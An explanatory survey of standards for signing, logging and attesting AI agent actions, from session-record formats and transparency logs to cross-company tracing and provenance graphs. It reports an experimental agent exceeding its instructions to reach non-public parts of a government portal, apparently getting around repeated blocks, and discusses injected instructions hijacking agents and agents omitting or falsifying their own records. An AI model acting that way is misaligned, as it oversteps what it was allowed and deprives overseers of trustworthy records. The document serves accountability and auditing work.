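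Some AI companies encrypt their models' reasoning, which the format allows, but an auditor then needs the company's cooperation to read it. Readable records preserve any malicious instructions the original agent encountered. If the auditor uses an AI system to search the records, an instruction that hijacked the original agent could hijack that system too. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele require software to sanitise such content before displaying it or passing it to an agent.

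### Signing the session

The signature uses COSE, an IETF standard for signing binary data. It covers the exact bytes of the record, which are normally sent with the signature. A verifier therefore doesn't need to convert the record to a canonical form to check the signature, which avoids TIBET's problem of mismatched hashes.

One signature covers the whole session, so software that builds the record during the conversation must wait until the end, or until a defined checkpoint, to sign it. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele acknowledge that until then, nobody can detect a change. If an agent works for eight hours and signs once, its operator has eight hours to edit the first entry. TIBET signs each event separately, which leaves much less time for undetected edits but requires many more signatures. Frequent checkpoints would similarly reduce that time in this format.

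The envelope around the record carries a summary with the session's identifier, the vendor, the start time and a hash of the record in its "unprotected header", which the signature does not cover. Anyone who handles the file can change the vendor or start time without invalidating the signature. The draft presents the hash as a way to check the record independently of the signature, but a forger could edit the record and replace the hash to match, and a reader who checked only the hash would not notice. Moving the summary into the signed header would solve this.

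### Registering a record

A signed record becomes harder to disown once a transparency log holds it. RFC 9943, the standard by Birkholz and colleagues for such logs, also goes by the name SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. They wrote it with software supply chains in mind, but the log doesn't need to understand the statements that it registers. Suppose the booking agency wants to register its session record, which in the RFC's terms is a "signed statement":

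1. The agency's software identifies itself to the log.
2. The log checks the signature and confirms that the required fields, such as the issuer and subject, are present.
3. The log applies its registration policy, which might admit only licensed travel companies.
4. The log adds the statement to its register.
5. The log returns a receipt, its signed proof that the register contains the statement.

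The log must also register its own policy so that an auditor can check whether the log followed it. A policy may be as simple as accepting every submission from an identified sender.

A traveller with the record and the receipt can check both offline, using the log's public key. They have to trust that key, and the RFC leaves each reader to decide which logs to trust. The agency can register the same record with several logs and attach all the receipts.

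The time of registration helps when a signer disputes a record. Suppose a thief steals the agency's signing key on 10 May, and someone later finds a record dated 2 May. The date is weak evidence by itself, because the thief could have backdated the record. If a trusted log registered the record on 2 May, the agency cannot blame the thief. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele point out that without such outside evidence, a signer can always claim that someone stole the key. Their format leaves registration optional, so meeting the fourth goal depends on whether operators choose to use a log.

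A log can also help with withdrawn approvals. Under TIBET, a second lender who sees an approved loan cannot tell whether the bank has since cancelled it. Birkholz and colleagues recommend registering a new statement under the same issuer and subject when the facts change. If the bank had registered the cancellation, a lender with access to the log could find it by searching for later statements about that loan.

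Most of the deceptions that TIBET's checks miss become visible if the bank registers every record as soon as it makes it, and if the auditor reads the log as well as the bank's file:

| What the bank does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Deletes the payment record from its file | The log still lists the record |
| Adds a backdated "human review" | The log registered it long after the date it bears |
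| Rewrites the whole chain | The log still lists the original records |
| Never registers the payment | Nothing |

Session records can contain names, passwords and medical details, so the agency may prefer to register only a hash. The log's operator then never sees the traveller's data. But if the agency later destroys the record, the log can show only that a record existed. The auditor would know that evidence is missing but could not recover it.

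### Proving that one record is in the log

A receipt would be impractical if checking it meant downloading the whole register. Logs avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, represents every record. This is the tree for a log of eight records:

```
                     root
              /                \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
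      h12       h34        h56       h78
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h8 is the hash of record 8, h78 is the hash of h7 and h8 together, and so on up to the root. (Real logs also put one marker byte before a record and a different one before a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.)

To prove that record 8 is in the tree, the log supplies three hashes: h7, h56 and h1234. The traveller already has record 8 and performs four calculations:

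1. Hash record 8 to get h8.
2. Combine h7 with h8 to get h78.
3. Combine h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 to get the root.

The traveller then checks the log's signature against that root. If anyone has changed a letter of record 8, the calculation produces a different root and the check fails. The RFC's sample receipt has the same structure, with a tree size of 8 and three hashes for the last record.

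Each extra layer doubles the capacity of the tree and adds only one hash to the proof. For $n$ records, a proof needs at most

$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight records need three. A million need twenty, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes up 640 bytes. In a simple hash chain, connecting the first of a million records to the latest hash would mean recomputing every link between them.

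### When a log shows two histories

The log's operator could collude with the booking agency and keep two trees that differ only in record 8. The traveller's version contains an order for economy class, and the auditor's contains an order for business class. The operator signs the root of each tree, so both readers' receipts pass every check and neither reader has any reason for suspicion. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation.

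The two readers can expose it by comparing roots. A log of eight records can have only one root, so two different signed roots for the same size prove that the log misbehaved. Outsiders can rely on this proof too, since only the log's key could have produced the signatures.

If the log has grown between the readers' visits, their roots will differ even if no earlier record has changed. The readers then need a consistency proof, which shows that the later tree contains the earlier one unchanged. For example, suppose a reader saved the root h1234 when the log held four records. Once the log holds eight, it can supply h5678, and the reader combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new root. If the log had changed any of the first four records, it could not supply a hash that makes the two match.

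RFC 9943 forbids equivocation, but it only requires receipts to support proofs of inclusion. Consistency proofs are optional, so a buyer choosing a log should ask for them. To detect equivocation, readers also have to compare what they saw, which a traveller and an auditor who have never met are unlikely to do. One individual draft on the IETF's site proposes a practical solution for agent logs, in which independent witnesses countersign each root. If a witness refuses to sign any tree that doesn't extend the last one it signed, and readers accept only countersigned roots, the log can't show two histories unless the witness cooperates.

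### Checking the software that writes the record

A receipt shows that the agency's key signed a record by a certain date, but not what software held the key. The agency might have altered its recording program to omit inconvenient tool calls. Attestation addresses this problem.

The word has more than one meaning in computing. Here it has the hardware sense that Birkholz and colleagues quote from the US standards agency NIST, in which a machine signs measurements held securely in its hardware and someone else checks them. A typical check goes like this:

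1. As the agency's computer starts the agent, the processor computes a hash of the software that it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. A verifier sends the computer a random number, so that the computer cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with those of approved software.
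5. The verifier signs its verdict, which the auditor can use without knowing anything about processors.

To extend this protection to records, the software creates its signing key inside a protected area of the processor and includes the public half in step 3. An auditor who sees that key on a record knows which program signed it. If the agency installs an altered recorder, the measurement changes and the verifier rejects the recorder.

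### TRACE

The most prominent attempt to standardise such evidence for agents is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The security company OPAQUE developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to it. The foundation will provide neutral governance, while the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work.

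The project's June launch page describes *TRACE v0.1* as a developer preview that may change incompatibly before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks, though this is not the number of users.

The page includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments:

| Part of the record | Content of the sample | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
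| Runtime | An AMD processor type and a measurement | What software environment was running |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, in "enforce" mode | Which rules the system was supposed to apply |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | Whether a transcript supplied later is the original |
| Appraisal | A favourable verdict and the verifier's address | Who checked the hardware evidence |
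| Transparency | A link to a public registry | Where to look for the log entry |

The TRACE record labels the agent's data "confidential" and identifies the AI model and the process that built the software. It keeps only a hash of the tool transcript, so an investigator must get the transcript elsewhere to learn whom the agent paid. A session record in the format of Birkholz, Heldt and Steele could supply that detail, and the TRACE record could supply evidence about the machine that produced the session record.

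The sample's issue time corresponds to 23 June 2025, but its registry link contains the date 23 June 2026. This is presumably a slip in an illustration, but a verifier should reject a real record with such a gap or ask for an explanation. The sample also gives a hash for the weights of a Claude model (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the agent calls Claude over the internet, the weights are on another company's computers, where the AMD processor cannot measure them. The auditor should then treat the hash as a statement from the model's provider, not as a hardware measurement.

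### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation can confirm that approved software ran, but that software may still keep poor records. For example, an unmodified copy of SWE-agent would pass even though its log would have gaps. Someone therefore has to test the recording program before adding its measurement to the approved list.

The measurement also describes the system only at the moment it was taken. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes checks at launch as well established but continuous checks during operation as "largely undefined". The Cloud Security Alliance also distinguishes a system that was clean when it started from one that stayed clean. An attacker who takes over the payments agent an hour after launch might leave the original measurement unchanged.

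An attacker may be able to change what an agent does without altering the approved program on disk, because the web pages, emails and tool results the agent reads can contain instructions. Likewise, if the airline's search tool wrongly reports that economy is full, a correctly working and fully attested recorder will preserve the false answer.

Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, lists other limits. A TRACE record does not prove that an agent's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. It does not contain the model's chain of thought, its step-by-step written reasoning. TRACE also does not defend the protected area against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use. If such an attack revealed the signing key, the attacker could sign records that the approved software never made.

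### Events that nobody submits

These limits matter for the first of the seven goals, that a recording should match what occurred. Suppose the agency's agent makes three calls to the airline and the agency registers a record of only two. The log issues a valid receipt because the record is correctly signed. If the third call came from a second copy of the agent on an ordinary computer, the attestation is also valid, since it covers only the first machine. The auditor then receives nothing that shows the third call took place.

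Birkholz, Heldt and Steele write in their discussion of security that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their remedy is an optional field that names the recording tool separately from the agent. The field holds only a name and perhaps a version, and the software that writes the record fills it in. The format can help an honest operator preserve an accurate recording, but it does not achieve the first goal if the operator is dishonest.

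Birkholz and colleagues face the same problem in RFC 9943, because issuers can register some statements and withhold others. They advise readers to accept only statements that have a receipt from a log the reader trusts. This works when the issuer needs the reader to accept the statement. Websites, for example, register their security certificates in public logs because major browsers reject unregistered ones. It does not work for records the issuer wants to keep hidden.

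An operator could bring more actions under that rule by requiring a receipt before each action. The airline's system might refuse any order without a receipt for the matching record, so the agency would have to register the order to get the ticket. This requirement adds some time to every order and covers only the systems that enforce it, so an agent that can book through another channel can still avoid leaving a record.

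### Balancing attempts against outcomes

The Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) draft, another Internet-Draft, uses a form of bookkeeping to detect omissions. Its "Completeness Invariant" requires every recorded attempt to have exactly one recorded outcome. In the flight case, an attempt could end in a booking, a refusal or an error, so the totals should satisfy

$$N_{\text{attempts}} = N_{\text{bookings}} + N_{\text{refusals}} + N_{\text{errors}}.$$

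Suppose the agency's agent handles 100 requests in a day:

| What the log contains | Attempts | Bookings | Refusals | Errors | Do the totals balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 88 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| All but the outcome of one booking | 100 | 87 | 9 | 3 | No, one outcome is missing |
| All but one booking and its attempt | 99 | 87 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Everything, with one booking relabelled as a refusal | 100 | 87 | 10 | 3 | Yes |

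The test catches a lost or deleted outcome, and an outcome with no attempt behind it. It would expose an agency that recorded its successes and dropped its errors. It misses a request that the agency removes completely or never records, and it does not check whether an outcome is true. An auditor has to allow for requests still in progress, which leave the totals temporarily short.

The test is stronger when an independent log registers each attempt before anyone knows the outcome. The agency then cannot remove the attempt after a booking goes wrong. To hide a bad booking, it would have to keep the request out of the log before knowing how the booking would turn out. This stops most attempts to cover up a mistake, but not a plan to mistreat a particular customer.

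A count from another party helps the auditor detect more missing records. If the travellers' agents together sent 101 requests that day and the agency registered 100, the auditor knows that one is missing. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as a request, because a program that retries after a lost connection may send the same one twice.

### Who should sign

AGTP-LOG, a draft about logs for agents, argues that the agent under audit should not sign its own trail. TIBET instead has each actor sign the records of its own actions. An agent's signature is useful as an admission because it makes the agent's account hard to disown. But it is poor evidence in the agent's favour, because anyone who hijacks an agent that holds its own signing key can make it sign a false account or skip the record.

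A gateway between the agent and its tools can sign the records instead. It can log every call that passes through it, regardless of what the agent reports, and a hijacked agent cannot use the gateway's key. Sharif recommends the same arrangement. But the gateway has no access to the model's reasoning, so the agent or its harness still has to supply that part of the record.

Separate keys also do little if the same company controls both. When the booking agency runs the agent and the gateway, separate keys protect the agency from a hijacked agent, but the traveller must still trust the agency. It could switch the gateway off for one order or edit the gateway's records before registering them. The airline receives that order anyway, and the agency cannot withhold or rewrite a record that the airline signs.

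## Following authority across organisations: the Kühlewind–Birkholz architecture

In the flight dispute, the booking agency can edit its own records but not the airline's. Kühlewind and Birkholz build their architecture on this fact. The user's software, each agent and each outside service record their own side of the booking, and no single observer watches all of it. A shared identifier lets an auditor join the records afterwards.

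Kühlewind works at the telecoms company Ericsson and Birkholz at the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. Their draft of 7 September 2026 describes the roles, the kinds of record and the links between them, and lists the detailed specifications still to be written. The field names in its examples are placeholders, so two companies could not yet build compatible software from it. The draft covers only the use of records after the event, when an auditor tries to prove what took place, and not their use to stop a bad action in progress.

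### Four kinds of record

| Type | What it captures | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it takes effect | The airline issues a ticket |
| Delegation | Authority passing from one party to another, with its scope and limits | The user's agent lets the agency's agent book |
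| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The user approves a purchase |

Each record has its own identifier, a trace identifier shared by all records of the same task, and the identifier of its "parent", the event before it.

The draft is inconsistent about who writes an action record. In the overview, the agent writes action records and the outside service writes "service records". But the list of record types has no service record, and it places the action record at the boundary where the action took effect, which for a ticket is the airline's system. An auditor needs to know who wrote the record, because only the airline's account of the order is independent of the agency. Kühlewind and Birkholz evidently want the airline's version, since they write elsewhere that a service's records should reflect the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. But their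 sample action record has no field for its author, which they leave to a future specification.

They are similarly flexible about how independent the record-keeping must be. In one passage, accountability requires an independent auditing service, which signs the records and registers them with a transparency log. In others, each agent may keep its own store, or the company that hosts the agent may also run the recorder. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that a company's own store requires more trust in that company, and offer log registration as a defence against a recorder that colludes with its agent.

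Kühlewind and Birkholz have no separate role for the operator, which configures the agent by choosing its model, tools and limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* includes the operator in its five layers of authority: the person, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. If a company loosened its agent's limits the night before the booking, no party in Kühlewind and Birkholz's scheme would have a clear duty to record the change.

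### Permission that changes during a task

A program that backs up files every night has the same permission each time. An agent may start with permission to search, ask the user for permission to buy, pass part of it to another agent, and lose it at a deadline. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat permission as a state that changes over time. Every grant, extra approval, narrowing, revocation and expiry gets a record, and an auditor can replay them in order to find what an agent was allowed to do at a given moment. For example:

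| Time | Change | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The user makes a request | Search for flights |
| 10:04 | The user approves a purchase | Search, and buy one ticket for up to €200 |
| 10:30 | The approval expires | Search for flights |

The agent is allowed to buy a €150 ticket at 10:05, but not at 10:03 or 10:31. A log of actions alone would show the same purchase in all three cases.

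Replaying the draft's sample records, which share a trace identifier and describe an agent that manages a calendar, reveals three apparent violations. The agent creates an event at 10:00, but the user doesn't approve writing to the calendar until 10:02. At 10:01 the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email, although no record shows that the agent had this permission itself, and a sub-agent is supposed to receive a reduced version of its parent's authority. The access token, the credential that the agent shows to the calendar service, expired in May 2024, two years before these events. Kühlewind and Birkholz wrote the samples to illustrate fields, not to tell a consistent story, but the method works, since an auditor who found these records in a real case would know what to investigate.

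The fields have a more serious problem. The sample transition record identifies the user who approved the change but not the agent that received the permission. Two agents appear in the trace, so an auditor would have to guess which could now write to the calendar. The delegation chain in each record is a list of names, such as the user and then the agent, so if the same user gives the same agent two separate tasks, both chains look identical. Mishra and Sharad proved that investigators cannot resolve this ambiguity afterwards. The parent links can separate the two tasks if every record leads back to the right request, but naming the delegation record in each action record would be more direct.

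Time is also harder to establish across companies than within one. Suppose the user revokes permission at 10:05:00 by their phone's clock, and the airline sells the ticket at 10:05:02 by its own. The clocks may disagree by more than two seconds, or the revocation may have arrived late. An auditor would need the airline's record of which permission it checked and when. The sample action record includes the permission in use, which would help if the airline wrote the record.

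### Finding where "cheap" was lost

Suppose all four parties in the flight case keep records under the trace identifier T77:

| Record | Written by | Type | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | User's app | Interaction | none | "Book a cheap flight to Lisbon on 3 May" |
| U2 | User's app | Authorisation transition | U1 | The agent may buy one flight with the saved card |
| A1 | User's agent | Delegation | U2 | The agency's agent may buy one flight |
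| A2 | User's agent | Interaction | A1 | Sent to agency: "cheap flight, Lisbon, 3 May" |
| B1 | Agency's agent | Interaction | A2 | Received: "cheap flight, Lisbon, 3 May" |
| B2 | Agency's agent | Action | B1 | Sent to airline: "one seat, Lisbon, 3 May, any class" |
| C1 | Airline's agent | Action | B2 | Received: "one seat, Lisbon, 3 May, any class". Issued a non-cancellable business-class ticket |

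An auditor could work through them like this:

1. Collect every record marked T77 from the four parties.
2. Follow the parent links back from the ticket: C1, B2, B1, A2, A1, U2, U1.
3. Compare the two copies of each message between companies. A2 matches B1 and B2 matches C1, so nothing changed on the way.
4. Compare what each agent received with what it sent on. The user's agent received "cheap" and passed it on. The agency's agent received "cheap" and sent "any class".
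5. Look for a later approval. Neither the user's app nor the agency has a record of the user agreeing to business class.
6. Compare the purchase with the permission in force.

Steps 3 to 5 locate the fault inside the agency's agent, between B1 and B2, so the user should take the refund claim to the agency.

The answer is different at step 6. The agency's agent ignored what the user wanted but stayed within the permission in U2, which covers any one flight. This case shows why Kühlewind and Birkholz ask the auditor to check both the user's intent and the authorisation. Access permissions tend to name broad powers, such as writing to a calendar, while a condition like "cheap" is recorded only in the conversation. If U2 had included a limit of €200 and this had been sent with the order, the airline's system could have compared it with the fare.

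### When one party's records are missing

| Missing records | What the auditor can no longer decide |
|---|---|
| User's app | Whether the user asked for a cheap flight, or later accepted a dearer one |
| User's agent | Little, because the agency's own record shows that "cheap" arrived |
| Agency's agent | Whether the user's agent really sent "cheap" or only wrote that it did |
| Airline's agent | What order the airline received, and whether it offered a cheaper seat |

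The second row is easy only because B1 goes against the agency's interests. An agency that expected a dispute might leave "cheap" out of B1. If the user's agent had kept no records, the auditor would see the word in the user's request but not in the agency's copy, and would probably blame the user's agent. With A2, the auditor would have two conflicting versions of one message but could not tell who was lying.

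With a signed acknowledgement, the agency could not deny having received the word "cheap". When the message arrived, the agency's software would sign the message's hash and return the signature for the user's agent to keep. Kühlewind and Birkholz do not propose this, but it would fit easily into their design.

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede three unsolved problems: a service that refuses to record, collusion by all the operators, and the alignment of the model behind the agent. The second is too narrow, because collusion between two parties often suffices. If the agency and the airline both falsely record that economy was full, nothing in the records of the user or the user's agent contradicts them.

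Kühlewind and Birkholz also point out that a role is a function, and that one entity can hold several. The firm that makes the user's app may well run the user's agent, in which case U1, U2, A1 and A2 are all its own account of events. An auditor should therefore count the companies behind the records rather than the roles.

### Carrying the identifier between companies

The auditor can collect the records only if T77 reaches the airline. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest two ways to send it.

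One is to put it in the access token. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for this, lets a person give software limited access to a service without sharing a password. The sample token identifies the agent, the service and the permission, and adds an "audit" section with the trace identifier, the parent and the list of parties so far. The other way is to send the same facts as headers, short labelled lines that accompany a web request. Under the names the draft suggests, the agency's order to the airline might include:

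```
Audit-Trace-ID: T77
Audit-Parent-ID: B2
Audit-Actor: agency-agent
Audit-On-Behalf-Of: user-123
Audit-Delegation-Chain: user-123, user-agent, agency-agent
Audit-Auth-State: U2
```

A signed token is harder to alter than headers, because changing the trace identifier breaks the issuer's signature. But the parent changes at every step, so the agent would need a new token each time or would have to send the parent separately. Headers can be updated freely, but any company along the route can also drop or rewrite them. The draft leaves open which to use. It also proposes two delegation chains, a cryptographic one in the token and a lightweight list for tracing, and a future specification would have to define how to reconcile them.

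The headers show the airline who is acting, for whom and with what permission, but the instruction itself, including the word "cheap", stays in the interaction records. The headers also expose the user's activity to every company in the chain.

Engineers already trace requests from one system to another in order to find faults and delays. W3C's Trace Context standard uses a header like this:

```
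traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The four parts are a version number, a trace identifier, a parent identifier and a flag that shows whether the sender may have recorded the trace. An engineer can use this header to follow the booking from the agency to the airline, but not to learn who the user was or what they had allowed. As the flag suggests, operators commonly keep only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough to find a slow server, but a traveller with a bad ticket needs the trace of that particular booking.

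### The gap in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI applications to outside data and software. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (30 September 2026), Duraphe calls MCP the de facto standard. He finds that it has improved access control but has no built-in standards for tracing and logging.

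Since the release of 28 July 2026, the latest at the time of the article, a company can decide centrally which agents may connect to which systems, using the same identity service that manages its employees' accounts. Duraphe calls this a real upgrade on earlier practice, which relied more on trust than on policy.

But a list of permitted connections doesn't help much with the flight dispute. Suppose the agency allows its booking agent to use the airline's system, and the agent places 400 orders in a day for 400 travellers. The identity service can confirm that the agent had access all day, but it cannot show which traveller's request led to the business-class ticket or what that traveller asked for.

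Developers can fill part of the gap themselves. MCP messages have a field for extra data, which could carry a trace identifier. Tool servers have also been able to send log messages to the connected application, but each server decides what they contain. Companies would still have to agree on how to describe users, delegations and permissions. Judging by the 28% in the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata survey, few organisations seem to have managed this even internally.

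### Signed mandates for payments

For purchases, a more direct way to protect the user's instruction is to have the user sign it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than sixty partner organisations. It relies on "mandates", signed statements of what a user has authorised. In the version published then, what the user signs depends on whether they are present for the purchase.

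If the user is present for the purchase, the merchant signs a cart listing the goods and the price, and the user signs the same cart on their own device. If the user won't be present, they sign conditions in advance, such as a price limit, a deadline or a requirement that the purchase be refundable. The card network and the bank receive a separate mandate showing that an agent took part.

Here is how three different signatures would affect the flight dispute:

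| What the user signed | What it settles |
|---|---|
| A cart with a non-cancellable business-class ticket at €1,900 | The user approved this ticket, whether or not they read the details |
| "Refundable, no more than €200" | The ticket breaks both conditions |
| "A cheap flight" | The user asked for something cheap, but the parties can still argue about what that means |

In the Kühlewind–Birkholz design, the user's condition passes from agent to agent, and if it is lost along the way, the records show afterwards where. If a mandate reaches the airline, the airline can check the condition the user signed before selling the ticket, so a careless paraphrase by the agency does less harm.

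Mandates cover only purchases, and they omit most of the steps that led to them. A signed cart does not show whether the agent searched for economy seats, for example. A mandate is also only evidence, and the card network's rules or the law still determine who pays. The two approaches would work well together, with the mandate recording what the user agreed to and the other records showing how the agent arrived at that purchase.

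### The Medicare breach as a test

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. The portal covers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

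The agent was an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to a company statement quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). Its task was to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in different parts of Victoria, and nobody had asked it to break into anything. When the figures proved hard to find, the model took steps that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

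Under the Kühlewind–Birkholz scheme, the facts would have been divided like this:

| Fact | Who could have recorded it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | OpenAI | Research spending on skin medicines |
| What OpenAI allowed | OpenAI | Answer using published statistics |
| Requests and replies | Both | Summaries, but no activity logs as of 25 September |
| What the portal was meant to allow | Services Australia | Disputed |
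| Whose agent it was | OpenAI, and the portal if the requests identified it | OpenAI disclosed it in September |

The third row matters most because OpenAI's two accounts differ. In an email of 10 September quoted by Information Age, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In the late-September statement quoted by Gibson, it said the files the model retrieved included credentials. OpenAI may have found more as its review went on, or it may have used "credentials" in two senses. If the portal had kept its own record of what it sent, Services Australia could have checked the first account without waiting for the second.

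A trace identifier in each request, saved by both sides, would have linked their records. OpenAI found the incident through a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". With an identifier from the portal's log, OpenAI could have found the run directly, and Services Australia could have identified every request from that run.

This would have depended on a gateway adding the identifier, the portal saving it even though it knew nothing about the visitor, and any intermediary passing it on. The gateway should be outside the model's control, because the model was already exceeding its instructions. Gibson reports that OpenAI's agents used third-party browsing and download services to retrieve statistics from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If those services didn't pass on the identifier, the institute's log might show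 only the intermediary.

The chain might also have led back to a training program rather than a person. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow for this by letting another program take the user's place when no human starts a run. OpenAI was both the user and the operator. It decided as operator to run the model with fewer safeguards, and no role in the architecture is responsible for recording that decision.

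Even complete records might not have settled whether this was a break-in. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent found a way around blocks that had repeatedly stopped it. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) examined archived copies of the site and concluded that the agent may not have needed a workaround. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Three days later, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways.

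The case involves two permissions: what OpenAI allowed its model to do, and what Services Australia allowed visitors to do. A delegation record could hold the first, but a log of successful requests cannot establish the second, because the portal may have let through more than its owner intended. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with a health reporting system in the state of Victoria, where its agents used an exposed access key. Gibson reports that the company said it was unclear how accessible the information should have been, because that depended on the owner's policies. An auditor would need a dated copy of each site's access policy, preferably in an independent log, but the four record types do not include such a copy.

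Better records would not have alerted Services Australia to the problem either. OpenAI held the evidence for four weeks before it sent the email, and the agency's security team took almost 36 hours to notice the message. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timeliness and method of disclosure inadequate. The department observed that AI developers have the clearest view of what their models do, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

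## PROV-AGENT: tracing an error through a manufacturing workflow

Each record in the flight dispute follows from a single earlier one, but many decisions have several causes. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States are developing a system in which a language model chooses the settings for a metal 3D printer. Each choice depends on sensor readings, a simulation and the previous choice, so one mistake can affect many later layers. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to record such a process as a graph, in which a record can link to any number of others.

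### The W3C's model of provenance

PROV-AGENT extends PROV, a general W3C standard from 2013 for describing where things came from. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a sensor reading or a car. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

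Seven relations connect them:

| Relation | Example from the printer |
|---|---|
| used | The simulation used the sensor readings |
| wasGeneratedBy | The scores came from the evaluation program |
| wasInformedBy | The evaluation used something that the simulation produced |
| wasDerivedFrom | The corrected readings are a new version of the raw ones |
| wasAssociatedWith | A scientist was responsible for the print run |
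| wasAttributedTo | The choice of settings came from the AI agent |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The AI agent acted for the scientist |

"Derived" is a stronger claim than "used". Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Painting the picture used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, a record of what an AI agent used does not establish what influenced its decision.

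### What PROV-AGENT adds

PROV has no specific types for prompts or language models. Souza and colleagues add a type for AI agents and two types of activity, tool executions and model invocations (single calls to an AI model). They record prompts and responses as entities. Each invocation links to a description of the model, including its provider and settings. All of these are in the same graph as the ordinary computing tasks, so an engineer can trace a prompt to the sensor data behind it.

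An open-source system called Flowcept collects the records. A programmer adds a line above the code of each tool, and Flowcept saves the tool's inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response. In the version that Souza and colleagues describe, the AI agent's record contains only an identifier and a name, although the format can also store the version of the tool's code.

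Flowcept's *Data Schemas* lists five relations for PROV-AGENT, and `actedOnBehalfOf` is not among them. Its absence may not matter much inside one laboratory, where people seldom dispute who authorised a print, but the flight case would need that relation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses it to link a sub-agent to the main agent and the main agent to a person.

### How the printer makes a choice

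ORNL's *Creating the lab of the future* describes infrared cameras and heat sensors that check whether each point on the metal heats and cools as expected. In the process that Souza and colleagues describe, this happens for every layer:

1. Sensors measure the layer.
2. A physics simulation predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer.
3. An evaluation program scores the options.
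4. The AI agent's tool puts the options and scores into a prompt and sends it to GPT-4o, a language model. Earlier choices and guidance from users can also inform the decision.
5. The tool reads the response and records the choice.

Here are the causes of the choice made after layer 2, with earlier causes further to the right:

```
choice 2
├── scores 2 ── options 2 ── sensor data 2 ── experiment setup
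├── options 2
├── choice 1
└── response 2 ── prompt 2
```

### Following a wrong choice backwards

Souza and colleagues name four questions that an engineer should be able to answer from the graph:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| What data led the agent to this decision? | Back from the choice to everything the tool used |
| How did the decision influence the workflow? | Forward to the activities that used the choice |
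| Which later outputs did it affect? | Forward along every link to the end of the print |
| Where did wrong data start, and how did they spread? | Back to the earliest wrong record, then forward from it |

Suppose the agent picked setting C after layer 2, and an engineer later finds that setting A would have been right. Someone has to notice the problem first, since the graph does not mark a choice as wrong. The engineer then works back through the records to find where C first appeared:

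| What the records contain | Where the error began |
|---|---|
| The scores and the prompt favour A, but the response picks C | The language model |
| The scores favour A, but the prompt gives C the best score | The code that writes the prompt |
| The response picks A, but the recorded choice is C | The code that reads the response |
| The scores favour C because a sensor reading was wrong | The sensor |
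| The scores favour C although the readings were right | The simulation or the evaluation program |
| The prompt tells the model to stay close to choice 1, which was wrong | An earlier layer |

A record of the computing tasks alone could not distinguish the first three cases, because all three have good scores as input and a bad choice as output. A log of prompts and responses alone would not reveal the faulty sensor, so there is good reason to keep both in one graph. If the fault is in the code that generates the prompt, the engineer will also want to know which version was running, but the first implementation does not record this.

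One example query is for the complete history of a decision. In their explanation, Souza and colleagues trace the scores back to the sensor data for the same layer. They list the previous choice as an input but do not trace it further. A complete history of choice 2 would continue through choice 1 to the data for layer 1.

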